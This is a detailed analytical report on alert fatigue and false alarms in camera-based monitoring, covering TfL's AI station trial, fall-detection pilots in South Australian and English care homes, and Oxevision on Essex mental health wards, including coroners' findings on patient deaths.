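Responding to fare evasion took more effort. In the last six months of the trial, TfL stopped blurring the faces of suspected fare evaders and tried to build cases against repeat offenders. The software supplied plenty of images, but station assistants had to recognise a repeat offender in person and file a report, which a revenue inspector would match to the footage. TfL received only a handful of reports, too few to build a single case, even though it had briefed the assistants face to face and found them frustrated by fare evasion and supportive of the plan. Staff shortages, which sometimes left the ticket gates open, may have contributed.

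### Wrong detections and unwanted ones

Supervisors marked only 1% of the 19,000 alerts, or about 190, as "Invalid". The bike and scooter alerts make such a good result from 20-year-old cameras hard to believe. TfL switched off the triggers for these alerts because the software confused folding bikes with ordinary ones and e-scooters with children's scooters, producing "high numbers of false alerts". Bikes and scooters accounted for 644 of the 720 alerts about crime and antisocial behaviour, and staff acknowledged 63% of the 720, or about 454. Even if they acknowledged all of the other 76, at least 378 of the acknowledged alerts were about bikes and scooters, about twice the number of alerts of any kind marked "Invalid".

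Some supervisors may have pressed "Valid (No Action Required)" when they saw an ordinary bicycle, simply because it was a bike. If so, the 1% understates how often the software was wrong. The figure also leaves out mistakes in alerts that nobody acknowledged. The share of alerts marked "Action Required" would be more useful, but TfL does not give it.

Other mistakes were easier to fix. The fare evasion software flagged parents who went through the gates with their children, especially around school hours, until TfL excluded people shorter than the gate. Sunlight and shadows over the benches also affected detection. No real weapon incident took place, so the six weapon alerts presumably came from the tests with the police officer. The team also checked recordings for incidents the software had missed and used them to improve fare evasion detection, but did not report what share of falls or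 intrusions the software caught.

The litter trigger correctly detected discarded newspapers and paper cups, but there were so many that staff became frustrated and TfL turned it off. Night supervisors asked for every trigger except "person on track" to be off outside operating hours, because they already knew who was in the building. Alerts were often redundant for the air traffic controllers too, who had often dealt with a conflict before the alert appeared.

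TfL divided the supervisors into three groups. Some used the dashboard on every shift and valued it. Others rarely worked at Willesden Green and forgot their passwords or how the system worked. A small group did not want to use it and did not have to, because TfL had agreed with the unions that use would be voluntary. In total, 25 supervisors and managers used the dashboard.

Acknowledgements fell in the later months. Alarm fatigue, changes to the rota or the novelty wearing off could each explain this, and these explanations can't be separated using the published figures. The supervisor's desk was probably part of the problem throughout. It had one screen for several applications, including train tracking, so TfL mounted a second iPad beside it just for the alerts. In the chemical plant experiments, the cry-wolf effect returned when people had a second demanding job, as station supervisors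 always do.

### The argument over the trial

Transport for London (TfL) argues that the software helped a small team notice more of what happened at the station and left every decision to people. TfL promised staff that it would not use the dashboard to discipline them or measure their performance. This probably helped win union support, but it also made it harder to find out who was answering alerts, how fast and with what result. To raise the response rate in future, TfL recommends considering whether to make the system an essential part of a supervisor's equipment. That would deal with the forgotten passwords, but it might also lead staff who still thought the alerts were not worth reading to press buttons in response to more of them.

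*Test tube*, O'Malley's magazine article about the trial, calls the technology "obviously useful" but says it raises serious questions about civil liberties. O'Malley particularly liked the raised-arms trigger, because staff who could not reach a radio during an attack could put their arms up and assume that help was coming. That assumption would have been risky, because the alert went to a supervisor who did not have to be logged in, and no violent incident occurred during the trial to test it.

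Civil liberties campaigners object to the monitoring itself. Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch called AI monitoring at transport hubs "a slippery slope towards a surveillance state" and demanded more transparency and public consultation (Big Brother Watch, *London Underground uses AI to monitor commuters’ behaviour in a new trail*, 2024). The trial provided some evidence for her concern. TfL first promised to blur all faces, but within a year it was keeping clear images of suspected fare evaders. It also acknowledged in its data protection assessment that passengers might not expect this kind of analysis and would have no control over the use of their data. British Transport Police have since begun a separate trial of live facial recognition at Underground stations (Professional Security, *Facial Recognition on London Underground*).

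The two sides are partly arguing about different things, but the missing outcome data matter to both. It is hard to judge whether watching every passenger is proportionate without knowing how many people got help sooner because of it. TfL told O'Malley that it was considering a second phase and that any wider rollout would depend on full consultation.

### Alerting a control room instead

On the Docklands Light Railway (DLR), a driverless part of TfL's network in east London, camera alerts go to a control centre. With no driver looking ahead, controllers with 1,400 cameras to watch have to notice a person on the track themselves or rely on someone at the station to raise the alarm.

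The DLR first tried detection software at Limehouse station. Plisner's *How AI is improving safety on the UK network* reports that the software detected some people going onto the track but raised many false alarms because the old analogue cameras gave poor pictures. The DLR then moved the trial to Custom House, which already had digital cameras. Engineers spent months adjusting the software and monitored its alerts before letting controllers see any. *Artificial intelligence improves safety along the railway of the Docklands Light Railway* (2022), by Keolis, one of the companies behind the DLR's operator, also describes identifying false positives before alerting the control centre.

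Controllers now have a 55-inch display just for the eight Custom House cameras. When someone steps or falls onto the track, an alarm sounds and live video appears with almost no delay. This system differs from the one at Willesden Green in nearly every way that affects a response, including the sound and live video. Controllers also get only one kind of alert, always about something serious, and watching for it is part of their job.

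Plisner calls the system highly successful, and Transport for London's *Inquest touching the death of Brian Mitchell* (2026), a letter to a coroner, describes it as letting the control team respond quickly. Neither gives the number of alerts, the share that were false or how long controllers took to act. The design looks better than the one at Willesden Green, but there is no published evidence that the response was also better.

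A control room would also struggle to handle the full Willesden Green list of alerts. If each of the Underground's 272 stations produced 55 alerts a day, controllers would receive almost 15,000, or about ten a minute. They can't help a passenger up from the stairs, so they would have to pass each fall on to someone at the station. It makes more sense to send a control room the rare alerts that may require stopping trains, and to leave falls and stranded passengers to staff nearby.

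Station staff may find many vulnerable people without software. In late 2025, Transport for London (TfL) introduced scheduled late-evening checks at 20 Central line stations. Its initial review of November found that the checks only slightly increased the number of vulnerable people staff identified, because staff had noticed most of them at other times. Camera alerts could also go to station staff first, then to a control centre if staff can't respond in time. TfL has already arranged this for emergency calls from nearly all passenger help points.

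### Track detection after the Stratford death

TfL's letter concerned Brian Mitchell, who fell from a platform at Stratford station and died after a train struck him. After an inquest in December 2025, the coroner raised concerns that the station still had no technology to detect people on the track and alert staff. TfL noted that accident investigators had not found that the initial collision could probably have been avoided.

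It also acknowledged some missed opportunities. Mitchell had been sitting on the platform for a long time, and a bag on the platform might have shown that he had fallen. The Willesden Green software had triggers for long waits and unattended bags. But the bench trigger went off about five times a day, and staff acknowledged barely a third of safeguarding alerts, so a similar alert at Stratford might well have gone unanswered.

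Detecting the fall itself would give staff a much stronger reason to act, provided false alerts were extremely rare. Two people, including Mitchell, fell onto the track from that platform in seven years. A system that detected both falls but raised one false alert a week would have produced about 364 false alerts in the same period, so only about one alert in 180 would have been real.

In December 2025, TfL therefore began a shadow trial at West Ruislip, East Acton and Mile End on the Central line. The software looks for people on the track, but staff do not act on its alerts. This spares them from handling the false alerts TfL expects while it refines the system, but it also means TfL can't learn from the trial how staff would respond to accurate alerts. TfL will start an operational phase only once it trusts the results. The trial uses existing cameras, including the analogue type that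 performed badly at Limehouse, because replacing thousands of them would take much longer.

Transport for London (TfL) planned to combine cameras with Bosch ultrasonic sensors on the Piccadilly line. Its *Platform Train Interface (PTI) Safety Detection System* (2025), a notice for a £360,000 contract, provided for a shadow trial, followed by a live trial if that succeeded. By July 2026 the plan appeared to have shrunk. TfL's *Platform Train Interface Trial* (2026) describes a "limited-scope" contract for laboratory tests and a shadow trial at one station, and does not mention a live phase.

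## Fall-detection cameras in South Australian care homes

In two South Australian care homes, alerts arrived as phone calls from people who had not seen a picture, so a carer generally had to go and look, whereas a supervisor at Willesden Green could judge most alerts by opening a picture.

SA Health, the state's health department, tested cameras and microphones from March 2021 to March 2022 at two homes: the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital and Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service. It then published an evaluation by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

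The pilot was a response to a 2015 case in which a hidden camera exposed a carer's abuse of a resident at an Adelaide nursing home, according to InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022). Frank Pangallo, a politician who had campaigned for bedroom cameras, told the Parliament of South Australia (2022) that the original plan was to spend AU$500,000 on at least five homes, but the budget had grown to AU$785,000 for two. The Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022), a ministerial answer, put the final spending at AU$839,564. That is about AU$20,000 for each of the 41 residents (out of 57) who agreed, or whose guardians agreed, to have the bedroom devices switched on.

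### How an alert reached a carer

The software monitored video and audio for falls, calls for help, screams and a category called "assist". If it detected a resident falling in a bedroom at Mount Pleasant, it sent a text message to an independent, off-site monitoring centre. An operator there read the message and phoned the home, and whoever answered went to the room.

Each alert went from the software to an operator, who phoned a carer. If that carer was busy, they sent a colleague. Each handoff could add a delay, and the operators did not filter out the software's mistakes. Alalouff (2022), in *AI video surveillance care home trial produced too many false alarms*, reports that they did not view any footage, although the system saved the 90 seconds before each event and the five minutes after it.

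An operator who could see the room might have dismissed many false alerts within seconds, but could also have intruded on residents' privacy. Dementia Australia's *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) points out that carers commonly wash residents with advanced dementia and help them use the toilet in their bedrooms. It was reasonable to keep strangers from watching this, but it meant that carers had to do all the checking.

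An outside monitoring centre makes more sense for abuse than for falls, since a violent carer is unlikely to report an alert about their own behaviour. But the centre's operators phoned staff at the same home. The "assist" alert was originally called "violence", and InDaily reports that this name made staff uncomfortable because the many false alerts felt like accusations of abuse.

### Twelve thousand false alerts

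Over the 12 months, the system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as real events, or about 33 a day. If split equally, that is 16 a day at each home. Willesden Green's supervisors received more than three times as many per site, but they could check an alert without leaving their desk. If the phone call, the walk and a look into the room took five minutes in total, 16 alerts would take staff at each home away from care for 80 minutes a day.

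Some of the 12,000 alerts may have been for real falls. A resident can fall, get up before anyone arrives and then deny having fallen. Staff at an English care home with a different camera system described finding a resident walking about when they reached the room, although the saved images showed a fall. The resident was taking blood-thinning medicine, which makes a head injury more dangerous. Even so, nobody involved in the South Australian pilot seems to have doubted that most of its alerts were false.

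The most common cause of false alerts was carers crouching beside residents. PwC said that a high percentage of the false alerts were "sit-fall" events, in which a staff member bent down on one knee. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* explains that the project added the sit-fall alert in October 2021, when there were already more false alerts than expected. False alerts then spiked because nurses constantly use the one-knee posture, which they call the "knight's position".

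These alerts reported an emergency in a room where a carer was already helping the resident. Suppressing alerts whenever two people were in view would probably have removed many of them. But it would also have suppressed alerts when one person was hurting the other, and detecting abuse was the reason for having cameras. A system that detected only falls could have used this rule more easily.

Other mistakes came from the rooms and the people in them. Stephen Wade, then the health minister, told the Parliament of South Australia in the pilot's second week that somebody flicking a bin liner had triggered the sensors (*Aged-Care CCTV Trial*, 2021). Alalouff adds that alerts were more likely in cluttered rooms and with residents who moved around a lot or often called out. The software also mistook objects, such as a coat draped over a chair, for people. Engineers made the microphones less sensitive,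 added cameras to cover blind spots, corrected the software and acted out movements to train it.

PwC traced part of the problem to the original design. iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* quotes its finding of concerns from the outset that the programmed events did not match how residents usually moved. More testing in a few rooms might have exposed the crouching problem before it affected two whole homes.

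### Unanswered alerts and undetected falls

During the trial, the project introduced a "pause" function for the alerts, and Crikey reports that staff used it 18 times because there were too many alerts. In the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one they left unanswered was for a resident who had actually fallen.

Chris Picton, who had become health minister after a change of government, compared this to the boy who cried wolf. The comparison assumes that staff had stopped believing the alerts, which may be true. But a carer who is lifting someone out of a bath can't leave to check another room, even if they trust the phone call. PwC described staff as both fatigued by alerts and overwhelmed by the work of answering them, and either or both could explain the missed fall.

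The software's failure to detect falls was a bigger problem than the unanswered fall that received most of the attention. Alalouff reports that it detected fewer than 2% of actual events between July and December 2021, and 22% between January and March 2022. Even carers who responded to every alert would have had to find most falls themselves. These figures are hard to reconcile with Crikey's statement that the system accurately detected real falls, or with Wade's early description of the technology as "particularly well suited to identifying a fall".

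The system missed so many falls that relying on it would have been dangerous. *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care* (Slater, 2022), a submission for the older people's organisation COTA SA, raised the concern that staff might come to rely on remote monitoring and spend less time with residents. The many false alerts at these homes may have reduced this risk somewhat, because few staff who had answered dozens of them would have trusted the system enough to skip their rounds.

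### Did the pilot make care better or worse?

PwC found no evidence that the system had improved or worsened the quality and safety of care. This does not show that it had no effect. The pilot covered 57 residents, its first four months were spent on calibration, and for most of the year the system detected almost none of the events it was meant to catch, so a modest effect would have been hard to see.

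Staff accounts suggest that the trial did some harm. According to InDaily, staff said that answering false alerts took time away from caring for residents and giving them medicines. Seventy per cent told the evaluators that the trial had not improved their ability to respond to safety events. Some employees who joined after it started did not know it was running. Dementia Australia took the pilot as a sign that video surveillance may disrupt care and lower its quality.

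Residents were mostly unconcerned by the false alerts, iTnews reports, and some found the extra visits comforting. Penny Pratt, the opposition's spokesperson for ageing, said that over-attending to some people was better than doing nothing. But a visit to one resident takes a carer away from another, who may need the help more.

The nurses' union had argued from the start for spending the money on staff instead. In *12,000 false alerts in failed CCTV aged care trial* (ANMF (SA Branch), 2022), the union's chief executive, Elizabeth Dabars, called the trial a failure and said technology was no substitute for skilled carers. COTA SA had supported the trial and was more forgiving. Slater described the technology as not fit for purpose "at this stage", but valued the lessons from the trial. PwC cautioned that it had not reviewed the technology's capabilities, and that the project may have allowed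 too little time to adapt the technology to care homes. Its evaluation is good evidence against this installation but much weaker evidence against fall-detection cameras in general. The government switched the equipment off but left it in place.

### How accurate would the system need to be?

SA Health and the homes had expected about ten false alerts a day, which managers called an acceptable threshold. Getting from 33 to ten would have meant eliminating about 70% of the false alerts. If crouching carers caused that many, fixing this one error would have been enough to reach the threshold. But nobody tested whether staff could cope with ten a day, and the threshold doesn't reflect how many real falls the system catches.

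Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, found that English care home residents at high risk of falling fell an average of 1.85 times a month. If the 41 South Australians with bedroom cameras had fallen as often, they would have had roughly 2.5 falls a day between them. That estimate is probably too high, because the South Australians were not selected for their risk of falling. The real proportion of true alerts was therefore probably lower than these figures imply.

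| | True fall alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% of falls detected | 0.55 | 33 | 1.6% |
| 22% detected, false alerts at the threshold | 0.55 | 10 | 5% |
| Every fall detected, false alerts at the threshold | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |

With 60 false alerts for each true one, checking every alert is worthwhile only if missing a fall is at least 60 times as bad as a wasted trip. Cutting false alerts to the threshold would lower that ratio to 18, and detecting every fall as well would lower it to four. Most carers would surely make four wasted trips to find one person on the floor. Better detection would have lowered the ratio by a larger factor than cutting false alerts, because the software missed so many falls, unlike the 99% sensitive system in the earlier example.

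### Newer systems in England

Health officials in Lancashire and South Cumbria had a similar experience with cheap radar sensors introduced in July 2023. Homes reported false alarms and significant alarm fatigue. The officials then bought about 800 Nobi lamps, which are ceiling lights with cameras and fall-detection software, and put them mainly in the bedrooms of high-risk residents. Capstick and colleagues, a team of local health officials and Lancaster University researchers, evaluated the result.

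A lamp sends its alert straight to the carers' mobile devices, which removes the monitoring centre and one handoff. It can also supply images of the fall. Each resident chooses whether these show the full scene, a stick figure or nothing, which is a better way to handle privacy than letting nobody look. After a carer closes a fall alert, the lamp stops detecting falls in that room for 15 minutes by default. This prevents repeated alerts while the carer is helping, but it also means the lamp can't report a second fall during that time.

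The lamps first ran in a learning mode, recording falls without alerting staff, and help took an average of 11 minutes to arrive. Once staff received the alerts, the average dropped to 2.99 minutes. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and it leaves out any falls the lamps missed because it uses their own data. Still, the improvement is probably real, because alerts are such a direct explanation for a faster response. An earlier pilot with eight lamps in one home reported a drop from 57 minutes to under two, so the size of the improvement may vary a great deal from place to place.

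Ambulance call-outs fell by 23% relative to homes without lamps. This evidence is weaker, because the officials had chosen homes with unusually many call-outs, and call-outs at some of them might have fallen anyway.

None of the seven key findings in the evaluation's summary gives the number of alerts or the share that were false. Comments from the homes show that false alarms still occurred. One complained of alarms for staff and cleaners instead of residents, and another said the system was too sensitive when residents moved an arm or leg over the side of the bed. Most managers nevertheless thought staff responded to falls faster. Most had not changed their night-time checks, so the alerts seem to have added to the rounds without replacing them.

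Other studies seldom measure how quickly help arrives. Capstick and colleagues reviewed 29 publications on fall-detection devices and found only three that assessed long lies, in which a person stays on the floor for an hour or more. All three reported improvements, but two concerned Nobi lamps, and one of those came from the manufacturer. The reviewers did not look for the number of alerts staff had to handle. Cornwall Council's *sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* used ambulance records to compare seven homes with the rest of the county, and added interviews and emails from staff, typically one person per home. Neither the review nor the pilot study can show how many alerts staff received or ignored.

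One of the few studies in the review to find a significant reduction in falls examined a hospital system in which remote staff monitored patients by video and spoke to anyone who tried to stand up or leave their bed (Votruba et al., 2016). Unlike the operators in South Australia, these staff could see whether a patient needed help and respond at once by telling the patient to wait for a nurse.

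## Room-monitoring alerts on mental health wards in England

Nurses on many mental health wards in England can look into a patient's bedroom from a screen, whereas the South Australian carers had to walk there. The nurses use Oxevision, which combines a camera in the bedroom with alerts on tablets. Half of England's mental health trusts, the NHS bodies that run these wards, have used it, according to LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined*. Two inquests have heard that staff relied on the screen when they should have gone in person.

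### What the camera detects and what staff must do

Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at the system's maker, LIO, described under oath how the system works in the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 13 October 2025* (2025). The inquiry is investigating the deaths of mental health patients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. LIO was called Oxehealth until August 2025.

The camera sits near the bedroom ceiling in a housing about a metre long, with two infrared lamps that let it work in the dark. Staff see each room as a coloured tile on two or three tablets and on a monitor in the nurses' office. The tile silently turns amber for a warning. For an alert, it turns red and a voice calls out "Alert, alert". Each trust chooses what triggers warnings and alerts, and after how long. In October 2025 the settings could not yet vary between rooms, so patients at high risk had the same limits as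 other patients.

In Essex, a red alert sounded when a patient had been in the bathroom for more than three minutes. The bathroom has no camera, and patients can harm themselves there unseen. Unlike a fall alert, this alert indicates only that the patient has been out of sight for a while, because the software cannot detect an emergency in the bathroom. Staff can respond to an alert by viewing up to 15 seconds of blurred video, but for a bathroom alert the video would show an empty bedroom.

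Oxehealth left each trust to decide how staff should respond. The Essex trust's policy required staff to check on the patient in person after a bathroom alert, and only then to reset it.

A nurse can also use the camera to measure a patient's pulse and breathing without touching them. The camera detects the very slight reddening of the skin with each heartbeat, and the software counts breaths from the rise and fall of the chest. The nurse first sees up to 15 seconds of clear video to confirm that the right patient is in the room and lying still. The software then freezes the picture and marks the areas it will measure with blue blobs. The nurse has to check that the blobs are on the patient, because the software can count the movement of an air-filled mattress as breathing.

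The software gives no reading for a pulse below 50 or above 130 beats a minute, or for breathing slower than 8 or faster than 39 breaths a minute. A missing reading can therefore mean that the patient is turning over, is hidden under a blanket or is dangerously ill.

Mental health wards already check every patient at set intervals, often every 15 minutes or every hour. At night, a nurse may have to open the door and shine a torch until they can see the patient's chest move. Cozens told the Lampard Inquiry that waking somebody four times an hour does not help them recover, and that a camera reading could replace the visit for certain patients if they, their clinical team and the trust agreed. This is a reasonable use of the technology, but it means one tablet can raise the alarm, carry out the routine check and, with an extra module that Oxehealth developed with the Essex trust, record that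 the check took place.

### The afternoon of 6 July 2022

Morgan-Rose Hart was 18 and had spent three weeks on Chelmer, an adult ward in Harlow. She had autism and ADHD, and staff knew she was at high risk of harming herself. They watched her constantly when she arrived but later reduced this to hourly checks. The Essex coroner, Sonia Hayes, recorded the main events of the afternoon in her *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2023). The times marked "about" follow from the hourly schedule and the three-minute limit.

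| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:06 | A member of staff sees Hart in person for the last time |
| About 15:06 | Her next hourly check falls due, and nobody makes it |
| About 15:28 | She goes into the bathroom |
| 15:31 | The red alert sounds, and somebody resets it without checking on her |
| 15:31 to 16:20 | Her tile stays amber, showing that she is in the bathroom, and staff try several times to take her vital signs through the camera |
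| About 16:06 | Another hourly check falls due, and nobody makes it |
| 16:20:37 | Staff find her unresponsive on the bathroom floor and start resuscitation |
| 16:27 | Paramedics arrive |

Hart died in hospital six days later. The jury concluded that she died by misadventure, contributed to by neglect. The ward's CCTV showed that entries on the observation sheets after 14:06 were false, and three workers admitted falsifying notes, according to INQUEST (2023), a charity that supported her family.

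Hart had told staff that she was going to take a shower, so anyone who saw the alert had an innocent explanation for it. They also had reasons to worry about her, but the red tile displayed none of this background. Somebody had delivered flowers to her by mistake, and she had tried to find out from relatives who had sent them. That morning she had tried to leave the ward unescorted, which her psychiatrist had not authorised, and nobody told the psychiatrist. Hayes found that these events had affected her emotionally and that no one had sat down with her to ask how she was.

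### Whether the alert stayed on

Accounts of the alert in Morgan-Rose Hart's case differ. *Morgan-Rose Hart*, published by Doughty Street Chambers, where her family's barrister practises, reports that the alert was disabled more than 50 minutes before staff found her. *Essex Mental Health Patient Died despite Staff Alarm*, a news report published by HSE People during the inquest, describes an alarm that remained active for over 52 minutes.

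The coroner's report largely settles this. Somebody reset the red alert on a screen identified as "display 01" about 50 minutes before staff found Hart, which also stopped the sound. The amber tile stayed on because she was still in the bathroom. According to the news report, the sound stops while the notice remains, so the alarm it called "active" was probably the silent amber tile. The news report's figure of 52 minutes also matches the time since she entered the bathroom, three minutes before the alert.

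One person silenced the alarm almost at once, and everyone who looked at a screen afterwards saw only a colour that did not require a response. This is a different failure from a whole ward ignoring an alarm for 52 minutes. HSE People reports that staff interacted with the alerts five times before anyone checked on Hart, and the coroner recorded repeated attempts to take her vital signs. Those attempts were bound to fail because she was out of the camera's view, and a failed attempt should have sent somebody to the bathroom.

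### Why the required check did not happen

Staff could reset the alert by pressing a button, without any evidence that anyone had been to the room. A nurse could press it just to stop the noise, as an operator in a process plant might press "accept". Staff could only find out whether the patient was safe by walking to the bathroom door.

Nobody has established who pressed the button. The system recorded the time and the screen but apparently not the person, so investigators had to work out who could have been near it. Hayes found that staff borrowed each other's security passes and that the trust had no accurate record of who held which. That day, someone had also received a visitor's pass that opened the nursing office, and the trust could not identify them. At the inquest, no member of staff accepted responsibility. INQUEST reports that a member of the trust's patient safety team confirmed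 to the jury that the person who pressed the button might still be working there.

The trust's own investigation missed much of this. About two weeks after the death, a matron learned that staff had not carried out observations properly, which led the trust to review the CCTV. But nobody examined the footage closely enough to act on the false entries, and the lead investigator left out important facts about how staff had observed Hart. Senior managers signed off the report knowing it had omissions.

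Bathroom alerts also gave staff little reason to hurry. People often spend more than three minutes in a bathroom, so nearly every alert must have concerned somebody washing or using the toilet. A nurse might have answered a hundred of them without finding a patient in danger. The rule was still sound, since a patient could die if staff missed an emergency and an unnecessary visit took only a minute. But staff have to follow it even though they have learned to expect that the patient is safe, often while they are busy with something else.

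According to HSE People, the inquest heard about "alert fatigue" and about meetings where Oxehealth, the system's maker, discussed how to stop staff turning the sound down. One suggestion was to glue the volume buttons. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026) reports that the Lampard Inquiry has since heard that ward staff muted alerts or lowered their volume. Citing the Guardian, it adds that somebody had muted an alarm when another patient, 16-year-old Elise Sebastian, died in 2021. A tablet with its volume down leaves even less trace than a reset, because the alert still reaches the device and nobody has to press anything.

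It is doubtful that staff had learned the policy before breaking it, since most ward staff told the inquest that they had no training in Oxevision. A clinical matron said that the initial training took place online, which may explain why the trust and its nurses remembered it differently. It is also unclear how much staffing contributed. The jury found that Hart felt staff had no time for her, but neither the coroner's report nor INQUEST's account gives the number of people on duty. Understaffing could explain a late visit, but not why someone recorded visits that never took place.

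The missed rounds did at least as much harm as the reset. Hourly rounds and bathroom alerts should back each other up, so that if a nurse dismisses an alert, a colleague on a round may still find the patient. But staff on Chelmer ward did most observations through Oxevision, against the trust's policy, unless a patient needed constant or near-constant watching. Staff who checked the screen instead of doing a round could miss a patient who was outside the camera's view.

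Even if staff had done their rounds on time, they might have reached Hart too late. The round due at 15:06 would have given them a chance to talk to her while she was still in her room. The next, at 16:06, would have found her 14 minutes earlier than staff did, but 38 minutes after she went into the bathroom. Between those rounds, the visit required by the 15:31 alert was the only check timed to reach her quickly.

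False entries on the observation sheets made things worse than blank ones would have, because a gap may prompt a colleague to go and look. The nurses in charge signed the sheets off as satisfactory even though these contained no record of meaningful conversation with patients.

### What the trust changed

In its reply to the coroner, Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (2024) said that bathroom alerts would now repeat every three minutes until the patient came out. The trust also renamed the "mute alert" button "reset alert", gave temporary staff numbered passes that they must sign for, and began retraining its clinical staff in January 2024.

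The repeating alert is an improvement because one careless press can no longer silence it permanently. If somebody had reset it at 15:31 under the new setting, it would have sounded again at 15:34 and then another 15 times before staff found Hart. A colleague would have had many chances to ask why it kept sounding.

It also increases the number of alerts about people who are just washing. A patient who spends 13 minutes in the bathroom would once have caused a single alert but now causes four. With 16 such showers a day, a ward would go from 16 alerts to 64. If staff had to visit every time, they would knock on the same door four times during one shower, which is unpleasant for the patient and hard for staff to keep up. They would more likely visit once, or call through the door, and then press reset until the patient comes out.

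None of these changes requires staff to visit the room before pressing the reset button. A trust could require them to touch the tablet to a tag beside the bathroom door before the alert would close. This would show that somebody had gone to the room, but not that they had spoken to the patient. If two alerts sounded together, a nurse helping one patient could not silence the other alarm and might turn the volume down.

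The trust told the coroner that practice had improved. It said its incident reports showed staff responding to alerts and following policy, with no resulting harm. Incident reports are poor evidence of this because staff file them when they notice that something has gone wrong, and they are unlikely to report resetting an alert if the patient then left the shower unharmed. Counting resets and comparing them with corridor footage would be a better test. The trust said that managers were making spot checks but gave no figures from them.

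The letter was meant to reassure a coroner who had criticised the trust's records, but it also describes Hart as an informal patient, meaning one who had agreed to be in hospital. The coroner recorded that she was detained under the Mental Health Act.

### A missing reading overnight

Nicholas Markham died in April 2024 in the care of a mental health service. His case involved no useful alert, whereas Hart's centred on an alert that somebody closed. The account of Markham's inquest, which ended in May 2026, comes from his family's solicitors, Ison Harrison. They are not neutral, but they report findings both for and against the family.

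Staff used Oxevision in place of face-to-face checks on the night before Markham's death, and nobody physically checked him for many hours. Staff seldom obtained his pulse or breathing rate. They were supposed to go to his room when they could not get a reading, but did not do so consistently. They repeatedly recorded "movement" in the notes without explaining it, and their last entry described him as asleep when he was already dead.

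Oxevision's camera can count breaths, but the inquest heard that the system does not raise an alarm if a patient stops breathing or becomes medically unwell. Bedside monitors in general hospitals do sound such alarms, although staff are often slow to answer them. Oxevision takes a medical reading of breathing only when a nurse requests one. In the background, it also calculates averages over five-minute periods if it gets at least 75 seconds of usable data. These appear on a chart, but the maker gave evidence that staff cannot use the averages alone to monitor a patient.

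Staff could therefore tell very little about Markham's condition from the absence of alerts on the tablet. The coroner found that some staff had misunderstood the system's purpose and taken too much reassurance from it. Staff were relying on the software for a warning it was not designed to give.

The limits on the readings make such a mistake more dangerous. Markham's family had raised concerns about hypothermia and over-sedation, either of which can slow a person's pulse and breathing. The camera would give no reading for a patient whose breathing had fallen to six breaths a minute, just as it would give none for a patient rolling over in bed. The solicitors' account does not show that this happened to Markham, but a failed reading still has to count as a reason to visit, because the sickest patients may be among those the camera cannot measure.

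The coroner concluded that visiting Markham sooner would not have saved him. He died of natural causes after inhaling material into his airway, which deprived him of oxygen, and an undiagnosed heart condition made him especially vulnerable. Staff failed to check on him, but his death should not be counted as one that a proper response would have prevented. Hart's case is different because the jury found that neglect contributed to her death.

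### The evidence that the cameras help

The maker's main evidence of benefit is a count of 1,774 incidents. LBC reports that in these incidents the system helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. Cozens has also said that it prevents serious incidents, such as falls on a dementia ward, and frees staff from paperwork.

At least some of these cases are probably genuine. A camera that detects someone on the floor at night will sometimes bring help sooner, as the fall-detecting lamps in English care homes appear to have done. But the company that sells the product counted the 1,774 successes itself. Without the period covered, the total number of alerts and a rule for deciding what would otherwise have happened, the figure cannot show how often staff responded properly, or whether they would have found the patients on their rounds.

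The figures on deaths have a similar weakness. The Lampard Inquiry heard that five patients monitored by Oxevision at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. EconoTimes notes that this does not show that the system caused the deaths. Wards install it for patients already at high risk, so the number means little without comparing it with deaths among similar patients who had no camera.

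Studies that compare wards, or the same ward before and after installation, should be more informative, but their results are disputed. The campaign group Stop Oxevision lists a paper on its website that reports a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. According to the paper's title, it found no statistically significant association between Oxevision and four of five measures of patient safety. The group has an interest in this result because it wants the cameras removed, just as the maker has an interest in its own count. A study with too few incidents can also miss a real benefit, and the title implies that the fifth measure did show an association.

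The Lampard Inquiry commissioned independent reports on these questions from a mental health nurse and two biostatisticians, who gave evidence in July 2026, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). That month the inquiry also published documents from two other trusts, including usage reports, an evaluation of a pilot, and surveys of staff, patients and carers. These records could help show whether practice in Essex was unusual. A fair test of the cameras would need to count self-harm in the same way with and without them, and record how often staff visited patients. Otherwise, recorded incidents could fall because staff had stopped doing rounds and were finding and recording fewer of them.

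### Patients' objections and the Lampard Inquiry

Some patients object to the camera itself, even when staff respond to every alert. Sophie Alderman, 27, died by suicide in August 2022 while a patient at Rochford Hospital in Essex, where Oxevision monitored her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that she believed the system had contributed to her daughter's paranoia, and that there was no clear record that Sophie had understood or consented to it. Smith also said its alerts had failed to protect Sophie. The infrared lamps in the camera's housing can give off a faint red glow at night even when the camera is off, so switching it off may not convince a frightened patient that nobody is watching.

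In March 2026 the health service ombudsman ordered the Essex trust to compensate a patient known as Miss B for failings in how it had used Oxevision in her treatment. In a rapid review, the trust then considered whether to pause the system or keep using it with immediate controls. It now leaves the camera off unless a patient gives informed consent. Stop Oxevision reports that a 2025 review had found only "limited assurance" about the trust's handling of consent.

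Asking for consent answers part of the privacy objection, but it also affects safety because a ward may now have some rooms that raise alerts and others that never will. Staff who are used to the tablets could assume that a room with no alerts is safe, as Markham's carers did, unless they go back to checking every patient in person. Cozens accepted at the inquiry that the platform "may not be suitable for everyone".

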